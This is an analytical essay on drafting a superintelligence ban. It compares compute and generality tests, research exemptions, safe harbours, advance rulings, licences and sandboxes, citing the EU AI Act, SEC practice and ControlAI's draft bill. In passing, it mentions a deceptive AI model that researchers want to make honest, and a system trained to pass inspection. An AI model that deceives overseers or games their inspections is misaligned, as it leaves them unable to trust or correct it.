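For people who fear an accident, the main defect of a ban based on purpose is that it wouldn't cover a company that sincerely expected its next model to fall short of superintelligence and was wrong. Prosecutors could still have help convicting a manager who forbade staff to test what a system could do. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that someone who believes a fact is highly probable, and deliberately avoids confirming it, can count as knowing it.

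Like the chemical weapons treaty, the American biological weapons law restricts agents by type and quantity as well as purpose, so prosecutors have less need to prove what an owner intended. An AI law could similarly let a jury consider a project's scale, although a large company could always cite its paying customers to explain that scale.

An innocent purpose doesn't always prevent an investigation. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, after police noticed the bacteria and laboratory equipment he used in his art. A grand jury charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he obtained bacteria, rather than with a weapons offence. A judge dismissed the charges in 2008.

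### Which tests work together

| Test | Predictability for lawful projects | Coverage | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | High, because developers can count calculations | Catches large specialised models and misses efficient general ones | Low, unless the limit keeps falling |
| Combined traits | High for narrow tools, lower for general ones | Close to the ban's aim, but may miss AI that only does AI research | Fairly high |
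| Perplexity limit | High for almost everyone | Covers language models and misses gains from reinforcement learning | Low |
| Proof of safety | Low until the regulator explains what it wants | Broad, and may spread to other harms | High |
| Purpose | High for people with other aims | Misses accidents and well-disguised projects | High |

A compute threshold and a test of generality work well together if the ban applies only to systems that meet both. Suppose it covered only general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A protein model of any size would be exempt, and a small university group that trained its own models would never have to ask whether they were general, because it couldn't afford that much computing power. Legislators could also publish a timetable for lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If they halved it every eight months, it would be 1.25 × 10^24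 after two years, and specialised scientific models would still be exempt. When a developer trained a downloaded model further, the law would need to count the calculations already used to train it. Otherwise a company could stay under the limit by training in stages.

Requiring both tests makes the ban easier to escape, so legislators would need other rules for the systems it no longer covers. They could make it a crime to knowingly try to build superintelligence with any amount of computing power. This would apply to a company that found a way to build it with few chips, and would deter hardly anyone else. Legislators could also limit automated AI research above a certain amount of computing power. That limit would cover the research system that Aguirre's test may miss, without restricting the university's small experiments.

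Perplexity and capability scores would be more useful as grounds for inspection than for imprisonment, because an inspector can look into a suspicious score and find an innocent explanation. Requiring proof of safety also seems better suited to the few systems above the limit than to every system that might worry an expert, because the companies that build those few systems can afford to produce the evidence.

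This combination would still ban or delay new general-purpose models above the limit, so the public would lose, or wait longer for, whatever doctors and accountants might have done with them. Better wording can't prevent that loss if the purpose of the ban is to stop those models. Legislators could reduce it by copying the MIRI team's protection for current AI, so that people would lose only future improvements. The sponsors of the American bill might refuse, because they believe some of today's models are already dangerous.

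## Exemptions, safe harbours and advance rulings

Even a ban limited to the largest general-purpose models would leave some laboratories unsure whether their work was allowed, especially if separate rules restricted automated research. Legislators can help them without changing the definition, by giving them a way to make sure they won't be punished for a project.

### Exempting research

An *exemption* takes a named activity outside a law. The EU's AI Act has two for science. Article 2(6) excludes AI that people develop and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

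Researchers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, so they don't have to wait for permission. A hospital team that trains a model on old scans to spot tumours can ignore the AI Act until doctors start using the model on patients. Joint projects with industry are less certain because Article 2(6) exempts only AI developed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A university that builds a tool with a company hoping to sell it probably can't use that exemption, though Article 2(8) exempts most of the work until the tool goes on sale.

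A ban on superintelligence couldn't copy Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research and development done before an AI system reaches the market. That exemption suits the Act because it mainly regulates products. But campaigners fear what a superintelligence might do before anyone sells it, and a company could truthfully describe building one as research.

Whaling law had a similar loophole. A 1946 convention lets each government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. After a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, Japan kept catching whales under these permits and selling the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it.

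The court assessed whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to work out the whalers' motives. An AI exemption could limit scale in advance, for example by covering only experiments that use less than a fixed amount of computing power. The university group with the AI agent would then be exempt if its models were small enough, whatever "material stage" meant. Legislators would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

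### Conditions that guarantee protection

A *safe harbour* is a set of conditions which, if people meet them, guarantee that they won't be penalised. Section 512 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998, has one for websites that host what their users upload. Without it, a website might have to pay damages because a user had posted a pirated film. Its main conditions are that the website must:

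- register an agent to receive complaints
- promptly remove infringing material after a valid complaint, or after learning about it some other way
- have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and follow it
- not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

The website doesn't have to search for infringing material. YouTube grew under this law, and it would be hard to run a site like YouTube if its owner were liable for every upload.

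A safe harbour doesn't stop people from suing, though. Universal Music sued the video site Veoh in 2007. The courts ruled that Veoh met the conditions, but the company had gone bankrupt by the time it won on appeal. A small AI laboratory could likewise run out of money while proving it had followed the rules.

Websites also protect themselves in ways that harm their users. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) that about 30% of the removal requests they studied were questionable. A website that ignores a request risks losing its protection, but loses little by removing one user's lawful video.

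For AI research, a safe harbour could require a laboratory to keep its model below a stated size, run it on computers with no internet connection and log everything the model does. These conditions are easier to check than whether a system "automates" research. The size limit would be necessary because campaigners don't believe that a disconnected computer would contain a superintelligence.

### Asking before the work starts

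An *advance ruling* is an authority's answer, before work starts, on whether a described project is lawful. American agencies offer several versions.

| Procedure | Who may ask | Time for an answer | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Anyone unsure whether a planned product or action would break securities law | No fixed deadline | Nobody formally. Staff say they won't recommend enforcement, but they may change their position |
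| Commerce Department export classification | Anyone who needs to know which export rules apply to an item | 14 days under the regulations | It doesn't settle whether another agency controls the item |
| Commerce Department advisory opinion | Anyone who needs to know how the export rules apply to a planned transaction | 30 days under the regulations | The same limit applies |
| Justice Department opinion on foreign bribery | Companies and people covered by the main parts of the law | 30 days once the request is complete | Courts presume that the conduct is lawful, but prosecutors can rebut this |

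To get a no-action letter from the SEC, a company's lawyer describes the plan, names the people involved and explains why it should be legal. SEC staff don't answer hypothetical questions. If they agree with the lawyer, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement on those facts. The SEC publishes the correspondence, though it can wait up to 120 days after the reply. Other companies can read the letter for guidance, but private investors can still sue, and a court can disagree with the staff.

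In April 2019, after months of discussion, SEC staff issued their first no-action letter for a digital token. It went to TurnKey Jet, which wanted customers to use tokens to pay for private flights. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, thought the token so clearly wasn't a security that the letter might make people think the law reached further than it did. An AI authority could likewise make a superintelligence ban seem broader than it is by formally clearing a spam filter.

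The US Justice Department's opinion procedure for foreign bribery law is the closest model for advance rulings under a criminal ban, but companies have obtained fewer than 100 opinions since 1980. They have to describe their plans to the department that could prosecute them, and the 30-day period for a reply doesn't start until officials have all the information they need.

Courts sometimes protect people who relied on informal advice. In *Postermobile v Brent* (1997), council officers in London told an advertising company that it didn't need consent for some temporary hoardings, and the council then prosecuted the company. The High Court held that the prosecution was an abuse of process. Even so, few lawyers would let a client risk life in prison by relying on an official's informal advice.

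### Licences beside a prohibition

Asking for an advance ruling is optional, whereas a licensing system forbids people to start without permission. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses research on human embryos this way, but some prohibitions, including the 14-day limit, apply even to licence holders.

A laboratory sends the authority a description of its project and evidence of ethical approval. Outside experts review the science, and inspectors visit the laboratory. A committee then decides whether the work is necessary or desirable for one of the purposes listed in the law, such as learning about miscarriage, and whether the researchers need human embryos. A licence lasts up to three years.

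In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, was seeking permission to edit genes in human embryos, which was then very controversial. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority approved the project in February 2016. Niakan's group could then do the work openly, and nobody had to guess whether a court would object.

The law also sets a maximum sentence of two years for doing licensable work without a licence, and ten years for doing work that no licence could allow. Under clause 18 of ControlAI's draft, by contrast, the maximum sentence for pursuing automated AI research is life, the same as for building a superintelligence.

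In a January 2026 parliamentary debate on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath and Lord Clement-Jones both praised the Warnock committee, whose report led to the embryo authority. Hunt repeated Baroness Harding's argument that the resulting framework had given Britain a competitive advantage. Clement-Jones listed licensing for advanced AI among ControlAI's proposals, but the group's draft bill doesn't provide for any licences.

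The embryo authority licenses a small number of research projects, and everyone can tell when a project uses a human embryo. But if every AI experiment that might improve a precursor skill needed a licence, an AI licensing authority would receive thousands of applications, many from people who didn't need to apply. Licensing therefore suits a few large developers better than it suits universities.

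It would also create something close to the approved group that Ball feared, although the authority could license several competing laboratories if more than one could meet its conditions.

### Supervised trials

A *sandbox* lets a company test a product under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. Companies apply in rounds, and the regulator picks those with a genuinely new product that could benefit customers. It agrees limits with each company, such as how many customers may take part, and the test usually lasts about six months. The regulator accepted 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds.

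Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues measured the effect of entering a sandbox in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. Companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to take out patents. The study uses differences in when companies entered to help separate the effect of the sandbox from the quality of the companies it attracts.

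Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped partly because investors learned more about the companies and partly because it lowered regulatory costs. That is encouraging for AI start-ups. But the sandbox may also have moved money away from companies the regulator rejected, so total investment could have risen by less than 15%, or not at all.

The EU has been slower. The AI Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026, but the EU moved the deadline to August 2027 when it postponed other parts of the Act. Spain started early and chose 12 AI systems for its sandbox in April 2025. In late 2026 a company's access to a sandbox therefore still depended on where it was. A company in a sandbox that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people.

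A sandbox for AI research would need staff who could tell when a system was becoming dangerous. Britain already has some at the government's AI Security Institute. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the Lords debate, said the institute had tested more than 30 models. Clement-Jones pointed out that it has only advisory powers, so Parliament would have to give it the authority to stop a trial.

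The cyber-defence start-up could train its hacking model in such a sandbox, cut off from the internet. A sandbox is much less suitable for a possible superintelligence, because one failed trial could be catastrophic.

### What the American bill offers

Neither Sanders and Casar's summary nor press accounts of the introduced bill mention an exemption, safe harbour or advance ruling. The closest equivalent is the approval process that Roll Call describes, which could let companies find out early whether the department objected to their plans.

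This would give a developer of advanced AI some certainty, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the department could approve a system with a forbidden precursor trait. A small laboratory below the 10^25 threshold might not be able to submit a plan, even though the ban on precursor traits would still apply to it.

The sponsors' summary also says the new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". This could help the alignment group that wants to make a deceptive model honest. But the summary doesn't say whether people may lawfully keep such a model while they repair it.

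### What the British draft offers

The defence in clause 22 of ControlAI's draft would be hard for a compliance officer to use, and it offers little help to researchers either. A person must have had innocent intentions, been unavoidably ignorant and taken all reasonable precautions. Universities and companies can't use the defence because it applies only to individuals.

Even a reasonable precaution such as asking a lawyer could backfire, because a researcher who is told that the project might be illegal can no longer claim not to have known. Clause 22 mostly protects people who had no reason to worry, such as a technician who repaired a laboratory's cooling system.

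Clause 23 requires the home secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people from reporting unintended results. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant and finds that it has become much better at hacking. If the company had taken the precautions the scheme prescribed, it could report the result with less fear of prosecution. The clause doesn't promise immunity, so the degree of protection would depend on the regulations.

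The scheme could also start later than the offences. The home secretary would have six months after the bill became law to make the regulations, but ControlAI's clause 40 brings the offences into force after three. During that gap of up to three months, a laboratory might discover something the government urgently needs to know and have no protection if it reports it. Parliament could easily fix this by starting the scheme and the offences on the same day.

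A separate clause gives whistle-blowers immunity "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement. The main offences are in two other parts, so the immunity might not cover a whistle-blower who had helped with a banned project. This looks like another drafting mistake.

None of these provisions lets a laboratory ask whether a planned project is lawful. Clause 26 lets the home secretary order someone to stop work that seems likely to break the law and could contribute to superintelligence, but nothing in the draft lets the home secretary promise that a project may go ahead. Clause 31 would let ministers delegate enforcement to a public authority, which would be a sensible body to rule on planned projects if Parliament gave it the power.

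### A university asks for a ruling

Suppose Parliament adds that power, and the university group asks whether its automated experiments are lawful if students approve the AI agent's plan only once a week.

The application describes the models, the computing power and what the agent may change without asking. After three months, the authority replies that a weekly plan isn't enough, but the project is lawful if a student approves each batch of fifty experiments. The students spend half an hour a week on approvals, instead of the 25 hours that the university lawyer's interpretation would have required.

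The earlier investment example shows what a quick answer is worth. A firm that waits for the law to become clear has an 80% chance of making £5 million. If the wait is only three months, the project is worth

0.8 × 5 / 1.1^0.25 = £3.91 million,

compared with £3.64 million if the firm waits a year. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to about £270,000 for the ruling, including its lawyers' fees. If the authority takes nine months, the ruling is worth only about £88,000.

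For a £100,000 project with the same proportions, an answer in three months is worth only £2,700 more than an answer in a year. A university group could easily spend more than that preparing the application. A ruling is worth far more if nothing else would settle the question, because without one the group might abandon a lawful project.

The group's funder, its cloud provider and the university's own offices also have to trust the ruling. In the earlier example, four cautious reviewers each stopped one in five lawful but doubtful projects, and together they kept 59% from starting. If each reviewer stopped only one in twenty because of a ruling, the figure would fall to 19%. The ruling would have to protect the reviewers as well as the group, and bind prosecutors. A letter like the SEC's, which its staff can withdraw, probably wouldn't satisfy a lawyer worried about a life sentence.

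The group also needs to know what happens when the research changes. Seven months later, the agent might suggest a training method that the application didn't mention. If every change needed a new ruling, the group could spend more time waiting than experimenting. The authority could instead approve a range of methods and require only notice of small changes. It could cancel a ruling if it learned of a new danger, but it shouldn't punish anyone for work done while the ruling was valid.

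### An authority that always says no

Officials at the authority would have the same reasons as a university's compliance officer to be too cautious. In the investment example, suppose a refusal ends the project and waiting a year would reveal what the law means. If the authority wrongly refuses more than about 7% of lawful projects, the firm does better to wait than to ask.

A right of appeal would help, as would a duty on the authority to give reasons. The authority could also publish the share of applications it refuses. A high share would give legislators reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove that the authority was too strict, since the applicants might all be reckless.

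### Delays, lawyers and secrets

Even a good authority can be overwhelmed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of American export licence applications were stuck because of turmoil at the agency that handles them. Guidance can be slow too. In the Lords debate, Lord Stevenson complained that codes of conduct from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, take too long to develop and often face legal challenges.

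In the United States, a company may generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. An AI authority could limit delays by using the same rule for projects below a compute threshold, with a guarantee that nobody would be prosecuted for starting once the 30 days had passed without an objection. For the largest projects, silence shouldn't count as permission, so a backlog would still delay them.

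Big companies have an advantage even when the authority answers on time. They can afford to write good applications, and they will probably apply first, so their questions will shape the early rulings. The authority could offer universities and small firms a short, free application form. It could also publish its rulings and let anyone with a materially identical project rely on them instead of applying.

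Publishing rulings makes some applicants less willing to ask for them, because a rival could learn what they are planning. The authority could leave out technical details and delay publication, as the SEC does. It would sometimes have to keep a method secret permanently because publishing it would help people build something dangerous.

Applicants also risk giving evidence against themselves. Clause 37 of ControlAI's draft lets prosecutors use information obtained under its monitoring and enforcement powers. If the same rule covered applications for rulings, a laboratory whose project was already under way would be unwise to apply. Parliament could bar prosecutors from using an honest application as evidence, but still let them charge applicants who lied or who carried on after a refusal.

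### Capture and disguised research

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The danger is considerable for AI, because the people who best understand the most advanced systems mostly work for the companies that build them. An expert at the regulator who hopes to return to one of those companies may not want to refuse its application.

The embryo authority's membership rules partly address this problem by requiring its chair, its deputy chair and at least half of its members to be neither doctors nor scientists involved in fertility treatment or embryo research. An AI authority could similarly take technical advice from company experts but leave the decisions to people with no stake in them. It would still depend on those experts to explain what a system could do, so it would need well-paid engineers of its own.

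Regulatory capture and the research loophole make each other worse. Japan could keep whaling for so long partly because the whaling convention let each government issue its own research permits. Neither an AI company nor a ministry trying to attract its investment should be able to certify the company's work as research.

Inspections are the best protection against a company that describes one project and carries out another. Clause 25 of ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a developer's AI system themselves and forbid the developer to watch, which would make it harder to train the system to pass. The authority could also compare the computing power a laboratory uses with the amount it said it needed. The university group's small experiments would use very little, so a sudden request for thousands of AI chips would be easy to notice.
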